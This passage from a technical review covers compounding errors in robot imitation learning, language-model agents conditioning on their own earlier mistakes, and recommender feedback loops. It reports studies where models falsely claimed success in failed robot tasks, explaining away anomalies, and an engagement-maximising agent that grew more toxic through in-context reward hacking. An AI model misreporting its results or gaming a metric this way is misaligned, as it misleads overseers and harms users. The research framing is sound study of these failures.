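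Each policy received the last two camera frames and predicted 15 actions. The researchers varied how many of these it carried out before looking again. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number. When the demonstrations came from automated experts whose choices depended only on information available to the policy, looking again after every action was best or nearly best in all four simulated tasks.

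In a simulated task of attaching a table leg, the researchers then gave the automated expert a hidden memory. For instance, it sometimes paused for a number of steps chosen in advance, or repeated an alignment movement. With this change, executing several actions at once was again an advantage.

Pauses in demonstrations can leave a policy without memory stuck. Suppose a person always waits ten steps before lifting an object, and the camera image doesn't change during that time. The policy is trained on eleven identical images, ten labeled "wait" and one labeled "lift". If it always takes the most probable action, it waits forever. If it samples from these probabilities, it is still waiting after 30 steps in about 6% of attempts. A policy that predicts 15 actions at a time and executes them in sequence can include the lift.

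Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding errors on the table-leg task by adding demonstrations and by using human-gated DAgger. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden memory, the best policy executed four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding errors mattered. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the advantage of executing four actions at a time largely disappeared. Three rounds of DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, slightly favoured executing fewer actions at a time when the expert had no hidden memory and made no noticeable difference when it did. The corrections reduced basic mistakes such as missed insertions, but the robot still kept realigning the leg because the corrections came from an expert with the same hidden memory.

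The result with 100 demonstrations agrees with the theory of Zhang and colleagues. With more data, the larger problem was that the policy couldn't represent the expert, because a policy that sees two frames can't copy someone who counts to ten, however many demonstrations it receives. The theorem of Foster and colleagues assumes that the policy can represent the expert.

Longer histories should therefore help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a two-armed robot on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, by the number of actions the robot executed before looking again.

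| Camera frames in the input | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions | Paper, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With two frames, the robot did better when it executed eight actions at a time, but with eight frames it did better executing two actions at a time. The best long-history policy beat the best short-history policy by only three successes in 20 on one task and one in 20 on the other, so these trials don't establish which is better overall. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and in the simulations. With two actions at a time, performance fell again at twelve frames, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that longer inputs require.

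Lazzati and colleagues studied the same question with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an older observation. They prove that chunking can reduce the worst-case growth of errors from $2^H$ to $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions, and that a delay of $k$ steps gives the same improvement. The older observation predates the most recent errors, so it is more likely to resemble the demonstrations.

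| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On the first set of tasks, the delay was enough to replace chunking. The VLA π0.5 also did as well with a delay as with chunks on tasks from the same collection. Hanging up a tool evidently requires something besides the delay. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy benefits from combining predictions made at different times. When they chose the delay at random at each step, success on the tool-hanging task rose to 71.8%.

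The two groups disagree about how much hidden memory matters. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between signs of hidden memory in the demonstrations and the benefit of chunking. But each task had only 50 demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors matter most when data are scarce, so both results may be right for the amount of data used.

### Going back after a mistake

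If errors lead a robot into unfamiliar situations, returning to a familiar one should help. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tests this in simulation on three VLAs without changing the models' weights. A small added network uses a VLA's internal activations to predict whether the attempt will fail. If the predicted chance of failure is high enough, a controller reverses the arm's recent movements and lets the VLA try again. The added network learns from the VLA's own successful and failed attempts, so nobody has to demonstrate a recovery.

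The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks, over 2,500 attempts per model and condition.

| Model | Without backtracking | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |

Both conditions allowed twice the usual time, and backtracking used up part of it. Doubling the time alone had raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Landeg and Tambe chose the controller's settings using some of these attempts. On the attempts they held out, the gains were 7.2, 0.7 and 7.4 points, so the benefit for π0.5 is the least certain.

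The gains support the idea that some failures come from positions the policy's own actions led to, and that these actions can be partly reversed. But most failures remained. Backing up moves the arm but usually leaves a displaced object where it is. Some retries may also have succeeded only because they were second attempts, which the comparison with extra time doesn't rule out.

False alarms can cancel the benefit of backtracking when a policy already works well. On one set of shorter tasks, π0.5 succeeded about 124 times for every failure, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would outweigh rescuing every failure. SmolVLA's success rate on the same set fell by 0.2 points with backtracking.

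*Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate method on a real arm. Its software, CoRe, generates images of how the VLA would continue from a recent familiar state, then moves the arm and any relevant displaced objects to match. In each of five conditions, π0.5 succeeded in 1 to 9 of 20 trials without CoRe and 17 to 19 of 20 with it. The researchers caused the disruptions by changing the instruction partway through or disturbing the scene, so the trials test recovery from environment shift and don't measure how well CoRe handles errors that the policy makes unprovoked.

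### Training on corrections from the policy's own failures

Unlike backtracking, DAgger changes the policy, and several recent robot trials report large gains. In *Recova* (2026), training on corrections raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5% on real tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. Adding separate recovery skills during use raised it to 87.5%. Over four rounds of training to draw a mahjong tile, episodes in which a person took over fell from seven out of eight to none out of seven.

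*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that a VLA's success rate at folding clothes rose from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93% over three rounds of DAgger. But ordinary demonstrations also helped, raising success from 34% with 30 hours of data to 84% with 120 hours. Without a comparison at equal amounts of data, it's hard to tell how much of the DAgger gain came from where the corrections started and how much from extra training.

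*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) makes that comparison for VLAs that control robotic hands. Starting from 200 demonstrations, the researchers added either more demonstrations or corrections that began just before a failure. At both 250 and 300 total episodes, the policies trained with corrections had higher success rates across the four tasks where an operator could take over. This result is better evidence for DAgger's central idea than a larger gain without a control would be.

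*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared a loop that retrains a VLA only on its own successes with retraining on both its successes and corrections. To produce the corrections, a coding agent examined the VLA's failures in simulation and wrote programs that completed the task from shortly before the mistake.

| Simulated tasks | Original VLA | Retrained on its own successes | Corrections added |
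|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |

The corrections also added data, so these comparisons are less controlled than the one with equal numbers of episodes. On three other kitchen tasks, the original VLA never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. Adding corrections raised its success rate to 30%. A policy retrained only on its successes gets no examples of what to do after the mistakes that made it fail.

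If a training set of corrections also includes the movements that led to a failure and labels them as expert actions, the policy may learn to repeat the mistake. *RePO-VLA* (2026) therefore distinguishes the steps before the failure from the expert's correction.

These results agree with DAgger theory that data from situations the policy reaches is valuable, but they don't show whether losses grow linearly or quadratically with the length of a task. SmolVLA succeeded in 61% of attempts on the long LIBERO tasks and in 85% to 95% on the three sets of shorter tasks, but the sets also differ in their objects and movements. A direct test would vary the number of steps within one task, as Foster and colleagues did in simulation, and at each length compare policies trained with and without corrections.

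## Experiments with language models acting over many steps

A language-model agent reads a task, writes a command or an answer, reads the result and writes again. Its outputs usually stay in its input, so it soon works from a history it generated itself, as a robot policy does. A robot that receives only the last two camera frames sees an earlier mistake through its physical effects, such as a displaced cup. A language model can also read the text of its mistake, and that text alone can make its next output worse.

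### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. In the main experiments the model replied without writing out any reasoning.

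All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Some of this is ordinary accumulation. If each turn succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of turns that a model completes without error half the time is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

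which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But this formula assumes that the accuracy of a single turn never changes, and in the experiment it fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall doesn't come from old errors carried forward.

A model's accuracy may fall over many turns because its input grows longer or because that input contains its own earlier errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They measured accuracy at turn 100, so the number of earlier turns was the same in every condition. When the artificial history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length.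 Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models overcame the first effect but not the second. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they got steadily worse as the error rate in the history rose. The researchers attribute this to language models learning to write the most likely continuation, since a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. One could see this as a form of self-delusion in which the hidden fact is how careful the writer is.

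Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed rather than to continue a text plausibly, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns helped. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier totals. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, because a model that ignored a wrong total and added up all the words again would reach the right sum, but its step would be scored as wrong. Either the scoring of this test allowed for such recalculation, or the models did use the previous total.

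Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps were still affected by planted errors. Prompting them to check the previous total before continuing helped in early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner. The same prompts made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models.

Gemma3-12B stayed correct for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. Shortening the history suits the running-sum task unusually well because the model needs only the last total and the next word. A shorter history contains less text and fewer errors, so this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of errors.

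The same paper ranks models by how many words' values they could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking is now dated, because these 2025 models have newer successors, and it measures work within one reply, not resistance to earlier mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues checked whether self-conditioning matters outside the running-sum task by reading another group's annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, as when an agent kept repeating a failed search. These are rough estimates, since an agent can also repeat an action because it fails to find a better one.

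### Errors, length and a lost count

Other controlled tests also find that errors and length have separate effects. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the correctness of what a model had written so far in a long answer. It reports that adding errors harmed later statements more than removing errors helped them. When the share of correct statements was held fixed, longer answers still led to more mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) compares cutting off old text with splitting a task into isolated steps, and finds that the isolation contributes more to reliable execution than the shorter input.

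In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) split a long task into parts that can fail separately. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its own answers stayed in the history.

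Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. Copying and adding failed on roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout. The chance per step of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.2% in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. This was partly because the most distant repeats, 150 or 300 records apart, could occur only late in a run. The rise also appeared when Serval counted only steps before the first error of any kind, so self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation. However, this check rests on just five late errors on each of two machines.

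Serval then changed one counter value in the history so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and was still ten too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. This failure differs from self-conditioning because the old error persists without causing a new one. Under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, adding one to a wrong counter is therefore a correct step.

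Putting a block of irrelevant text before each record also caused counter errors in all 20 runs, but did not clearly change copying or adding. A list of the codes seen so far reduced mistakes with duplicates but caused counter errors in every run. In a further test of 200 steps, the irrelevant text caused counter errors in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder of the count followed it each time. With a single reminder after the first error, the counter recovered and stayed correct to the end in only 4 of 15 runs. Serval's script always had the true count, whereas a real agent would need a reliable record outside the model.

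### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning does not make a model immune to a wrong solution to the problem at hand, although the running-sum result might suggest that it would. They gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong draft solution and told them to check the draft before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 21 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

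| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |

The wrong draft did little or no harm to the strongest models' performance, here and on three similar sets of problems. It hurt weaker models even when they were explicitly told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it.

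The drafts came from three strong open models, so most of the tested models were given mistakes that other models had made. In one experiment, however, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous solution, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

These findings are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues. A reasoning model apparently had little need to examine its earlier answers when computing the running sum, but it has to read a draft closely to check it. Reasoning may protect a model mainly when the task doesn't require it to examine its earlier answers.

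Repeating a wrong answer makes the problem worse. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put the same wrong answer into one or more earlier turns and then asked the question again. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10% to 42% after one such turn and by 24% to 62% after five. Seven small models were also tested on graduate-level science questions with four options each. After ten repetitions, the planted answer made up at least 75% of every model's wrong answers, compared with the third expected if the model picked wrong options at random. The planted answers were random wrong options, so the models weren't just repeating mistakes they were already inclined to make.

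### When the history includes consequences

An agent that acts on an environment sees the results of its actions as well as its own outputs, so a record of failure can be useful. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested current models as controllers of a simulated robot arm. In each of the 40 tasks, the obvious approach fails however often the robot repeats it, because of a trap such as a key that turns the unusual way or a transparent lid on a box.

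The models had up to three attempts and received a success or failure signal after each one. One condition carried the model's whole history into the next attempt, while the other used a fresh copy with no memory for each retry. The table covers the tasks that restarted from the same scene.

| Model | First attempt | Within three, fresh copies | Within three, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
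| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

The fresh copies show how much a model gains from trying again. The rest of the gain, more than 20 percentage points for both models, comes from the history. The model can learn something about the lock when a key jams, whereas a wrong total in the running sum gives it no information about the next word. This fits the rule of Ortega and colleagues that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

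The models also corrected many mistakes without being told about them. In 87% of its successful first attempts, GPT-6 Astra made an error and corrected it. The models did much worse when the failure was hard to see. In two such tasks, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model's reasoning mentioned something odd and then explained it away. For example, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube until it met resistance, concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, and released it on the transparent lid.

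Xie and colleagues turned these findings into short instructions for the model to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps, and change at least one important physical choice on each retry. With these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, but its first-attempt success rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

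*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from an average of 72% of their own errors in successful runs and 38% in unsuccessful ones. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, since easier tasks make both more likely.

Removing an error from an agent's history can make later decisions worse if the error's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a planning task, after the agent had entered a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over from an exact copy of the situation. With the history unchanged, these models got 50% of the next few values right. They got 44% right when the researchers rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan. They got 66% right when the researchers left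 the error visible and added a note with the correct value.

About three quarters of the note's benefit was on the value it named, so much of the gain came from giving the model an answer. The loss from the rewritten history is harder to explain, since that history also contained the correct value. The model may treat the step as finished and not return to it, but performance also fell on values that the edit hadn't changed.

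A second experiment used simulated apps with a shared database. After an agent had changed the database, Pakhomov and colleagues independently varied whether the change remained there and whether the message in the history reported success or failure. A model then took over, and the table shows how often it completed the whole task.

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
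| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

A false message lowered performance by 17 percentage points in one case and 10 in the other. When the message wrongly reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the change. This left a duplicate in about half of the cases where the original step had added an entry. Software that summarises or tidies an agent's history can therefore do damage if it makes the record look better than the actual state of the files or database.

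Even when feedback is accurate, an agent can use it to get better at the wrong thing. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. This happens without retraining, because the feedback reaches the model only through its input. The paper concludes that tests on fixed datasets miss the worst of this behaviour, because in such tests a model's output never affects what it reads next. The robot tasks did not carry this risk, because the agent's goal was also what the researchers wanted.

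### Whether language models explore

Seeing its own earlier choices can also make a model less likely to try anything else. Nam and colleagues found this even when the earlier answers were good. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from real users, 50 times each, and got an average of about 49 different replies per question. The average fell to about 8 after five earlier turns containing one of the model's own replies.

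Bandit problems are the standard test of exploration. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) found that, of the arrangements they tried, only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and given a summary of each option's past results instead of the raw history. The models they tested are now old, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

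Average reward can hide a failure to explore, because most runs may go well while a few get permanently stuck on a worse option. *DORA Explorer* (2026) therefore also counts runs in which the model never chooses the best option in the second half. For example, a player may have two options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, try each once, and from then on pick the one with the higher average reward. There is a 16% chance that the better option fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then zero and the other's can never fall to zero, so the player never tries the better option again.

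*Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that the meaning of the options' labels biases how language models explore. Algorithms such as Thompson sampling ignore the labels, because a bandit problem assumes they carry no information about the rewards. A language model has associations with the labels from its training text, which can help if the labels are informative but mislead it otherwise.

Xie and colleagues found a related weakness in current models using robot tasks with hidden shapes or physical properties. They restarted models from failed attempts at these tasks. Models told only that the attempt had failed tended to repeat the same basic choice, often with a different speed or force. Revealing the hidden cause raised the share of runs in which Opus 5.5 recovered from 43% to 93%, and GPT-6 Astra from 29% to 71%. The models could usually carry out the right action but had failed to come up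 with it on their own.

### Whose histories a model trains on

The remedies described so far do not change the model's weights. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to handle histories produced by their own actions in software engineering, where an agent searches a codebase, edits files and submits a fix. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the teacher was a 30-billion-weight model specialised in code.

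In this version of DAgger, a random draw before each turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The student trains on the action the teacher would take at every turn, including the turns where the student acts. In a second version, the student begins the episode and the teacher finishes it.

The main alternatives differ in whose histories they use and what the student learns from them. Ordinary copying trains the student on the teacher's successful episodes. On-policy distillation lets the student act alone and adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's, which requires access to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning also lets the student act alone, but the only signal is whether the finished fix passes the tests. The last two columns give the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software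 problems.

| Training | Who acts | What the student learns from | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Test results at the end | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying | Teacher | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, teacher finishes | Student, then teacher | Teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
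| DAgger, alternating turns | Both | Teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Alternating turns beat the best older method by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger one, or about 18 and 17 more solutions on the 466 problems that Li and colleagues could run. On 100 problems held back from the training collection, the lead was only one problem for the smaller student and three for the larger. The gains are modest, but they favor alternating turns for both students.

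These scores are useful only for comparing the methods with each other. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Even the comparison between methods is uneven for reinforcement learning, which trained on 293 tasks while the others had 2,338 available.

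Li and colleagues also measured the effect of self-generated histories more directly. They let the 4B student act alone and compared its action probabilities with the teacher's in the situations it reached. With ordinary copying, the divergence between them fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as further training on the teacher's histories made the student less like the teacher when acting alone. With either version of DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

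On-policy distillation also trains on the student's histories, but the student improved more slowly at first. After about 3,000 training samples, it solved 13% of a subset of 100 benchmark problems, compared with 20% for alternating turns. An untrained student often gets stuck early, so the teacher ends up advising on situations from which little progress is possible. Alternating turns avoids this at first, but the mixed histories differ from those the student will produce alone. The chance that the student wrote all of the first ten turns is about 0.1% if the teacher takes half the turns, and 35% if it takes a tenth. The method therefore depends on reducing the teacher's share.

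Another approach, which needs no teacher, is to plant mistakes in the training prompts. Nam and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. On questions about other people's beliefs and intentions, with three wrong answers already in the conversation, Gemma 2 2B scored 69.5% after this training and 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's average on science and general-knowledge questions was about the same with either kind of training. The improvement also didn't reliably carry over to a series of the model's own attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that a question the model got wrong by itself may be too hard for it, and learning to ignore planted errors doesn't give it the ability to answer.

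## Simulated and live feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which pick the videos, songs or products a person sees, normally train on their own histories, whereas a language-model agent does so only if a researcher arranges it. People can click only on what one version of the recommender shows them, and their clicks train the next version.

Suppose listeners would play either of two songs 20% of the times it is shown. If the recommender shows one song to 900 people and the other to 100, the log will contain about 180 plays of the first and 20 of the second. A model that learns from play counts will rank the first song far higher, and a third song that nobody saw won't appear in the log at all. This is called exposure bias. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, point out that the training records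 contain only items an earlier policy chose to show, while the deployed model has to score a much wider set of candidates.

Many newer recommenders are transformers that predict the next item much as a language model predicts the next word. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, describe the usual design. Each item has a short code, for example three numbers, and similar items often share some of them. The transformer reads the codes of the items a user has clicked or bought, predicts the first number of the next item's code, then predicts the second given the first, and so on. The probability of item $i$ after history $H$ is therefore

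$$p(i\mid H)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}p\big(c_l(i)\mid H,\,c_1(i),\dots,c_{l-1}(i)\big),$$

where $c_l(i)$ is the $l$-th of the $L$ numbers in the item's code. If each of three numbers can take 256 values, the model can name almost 17 million items while choosing among only 256 options at a time. Older sequential recommenders give each item a single label and score every item directly. Both kinds train by predicting the next item in the log, so they imitate choices that a user and an earlier recommender made together.

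### Fifteen rounds with simulated shoppers

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole feedback loop between shoppers and a recommender. An information cocoon is the narrow range of content a person sees when a recommender keeps reinforcing the same interests. The simulation used the Amazon histories of 4,905 people who had reviewed office products and 19,412 who had reviewed toys. A language model wrote a profile of each person's interests, and Qwen3-8B then chose products in that person's place.

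The researchers compared two older recommender designs, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every simulated shopper five products, and the shopper picked one. The researchers added the picks to the data and retrained the recommender before the next round.

One measure was the overlap between two shoppers' lists, which is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five products score 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. Another measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the recommender shows all products equally often and close to 1 if a few products make up almost all its recommendations.

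| Model | Overlap, office products, round 15 | Overlap, toys, round 15 | Gini, toys, round 1 | Gini, toys, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to cocoons. The office-product results support this, but the toy results are mixed. OneRec ended with more overlap than either older design, and both generative models concentrated on fewer toys than Mamba4Rec from the first round to the last. If 3% of the toys shared all the places equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.970, and if 24% did, it would be 0.760. The range of product categories on each shopper's list also narrowed in almost every comparison, and the initial narrowing was sharpest for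 the older designs.

Generative models lost the most variety in the early part of the item code. When TIGER recommended office products, the first number's entropy (a measure of variety) fell by 54% over the 15 rounds, compared with 13% for the last number. The ten most common first numbers accounted for 27% of recommendations in round 1 and 87% in round 15. Because the first number limits what can follow, TIGER sent most shoppers to a few broad groups of products while still varying the products within each group.

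The data used to build the codes also affected how much variety was lost, though not consistently. One set of codes came from product titles and descriptions, and the other from records of which products the same people had chosen. TIGER lost more variety on office products with the second set, perhaps because those codes already reflected which products were popular. OneRec's loss on office products was about the same with either set, and on toys it lost less variety with the second set in the later results.

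Larger models kept more of the codes in use. In round 15 on toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 233 of the 256 possible values for the last number of the code, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version used 70. The difference was smaller on office products.

### Recording recommendations as choices

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) did not simulate users' choices. They divided the later part of three datasets (MovieLens film ratings, Amazon book reviews and Yelp reviews) into five periods. In each period, every active user received as many recommendations as items they had actually consumed. In the main test, the researchers recorded all the recommendations as consumed and retrained the recommender on them. In a second test, half of the new records were recommendations and half were items the user had actually consumed.

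The contrast was clearest when A-LLMRec, a system in which a language model picks the items, was tested on the film data. When all the new records were recommendations, its recall (the share of a user's real later choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6% between the first and last periods. It rose by 24% when half of them were real. Park and colleagues suggest that real choices anchor the loop to human behaviour. But the real records also gave the model new information about each person's tastes, which could have raised recall even if the recommendations did no harm. Training on the real half alone would separate the two effects.

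They also checked which item in a user's history received the most attention, meaning the largest weight in the transformer's calculation. When all the new records were recommendations, that item was an earlier recommendation for 86% to 92% of users. When half were, the share was 45% to 65%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on the model's own output, but a preference for recent items could explain much of it. If the model favored recent items regardless of their source, replacing half of them with real choices would halve the first range, to 43% to 46%.

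Recommendations also drifted further towards popular items over the five periods. Depending on the dataset, 4% to 13% of A-LLMRec's recommendations were items that weren't in the catalogue. A-LLMRec used OPT-6.7B, an old and small language model, so current models may produce fewer of these.

Both simulations tie behaviour to recommendations more closely than is usual in practice. The simulated shoppers had to pick one of five products even if they liked none of them, and EchoTrace counted its recommendations as consumed whatever the person would have thought of them. Real users can ignore a list, search for something else or leave. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their shoppers against real behaviour and ran each setting only once. All their shoppers also used the same language model, whose biases could make their choices more alike. By round 15, simulated picks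 outnumbered real records in a typical history, since the average person started with only about 11 office products or 9 toys.

These simulations are therefore more useful for comparing recommenders under the same artificial conditions than for predicting how fast recommendations would narrow on a real platform. Even the comparisons could change if shoppers could refuse recommendations.

### Why popular items might gain further

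Han and colleagues describe mathematically two ways recommendations could become more concentrated. The first can occur in a single round of training. A transformer weights each item in its input in proportion to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a relevance score. Suppose 60% of the films in a user's history are comedies and 40% are dramas. If all the films have equal scores, comedies receive 1.5 times the total weight of dramas. If training raises the score of each comedy by 0.5, the ratio becomes $1.5\times e^{0.5}\approx 2.5$, and comedies receive 71% of the weight.

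Common items appear in more training examples, so early training raises their scores more. The proof assumes that later training doesn't undo this difference. That is a strong assumption, because the training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the data, and a model at this minimum wouldn't exaggerate popularity. The proof also analyzes one attention component in isolation, with a simplified loss.

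The second way involves retraining in rounds on data that mix users' own choices with choices drawn from an earlier model, as when autoplay selects the next video. Each new model reproduces the frequencies in this mixture. Han and colleagues measure concentration by $S$, the probability that two independent choices are the same item, and conclude that $S$ rises with repeated retraining.

How far it rises depends on the amount of data. If every round has $n$ records and a share $\alpha$ of them comes from the previous model, the expected concentration in their setting approaches

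$$S_\infty = S_0+\frac{1-S_0}{n(1-\alpha^2)+\alpha},$$

where $S_0$ is the concentration of users' own choices. With ten equally popular items, $S_0$ is 0.1. If the model makes 90% of the choices, $S$ approaches 0.105 with 1,000 records per round and 0.29 with 20. The second figure is as concentrated as an even choice among three or four items.

When data is scarce, an item can disappear from recommendations by chance until a user finds it independently. A language model can lose rare phrases in the same way when it retrains on its own text. This matters most where there are few records, as with unusual tastes. It doesn't favour popular items on average, because each item's expected share stays the same.

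A recommender that shows only its top five products is more prone to concentration, because a tiny lead in score can put a product on every list. The model of Han and colleagues omits this effect because it draws items in proportion to their probabilities. This effect may help explain why concentration rose so quickly for some of the simulated recommenders.

### Results from working platforms

Companies usually evaluate a new recommender with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one and compares the two groups' averages. Felekis and colleagues ran such a test at Spotify to evaluate a remedy for exposure bias.

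A song's features can reveal which kinds of listeners an earlier system showed it to. A model can use this as a shortcut to predict plays in the log, but the shortcut fails when the model scores songs that the earlier system wouldn't have shown to those listeners. The remedy penalizes the model during training if its internal description of a song contains information about the listener or the session. The model still receives that information separately, and the remedy requires no new data.

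The first test of this used real features of users and videos from KuaiRand, a public dataset, with artificial clicks and an artificial shortcut. The metric was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked video above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Randomising the shortcut lowered the ordinary model's AUC from 0.725 to 0.691, and the new model's only from 0.722 to 0.721.

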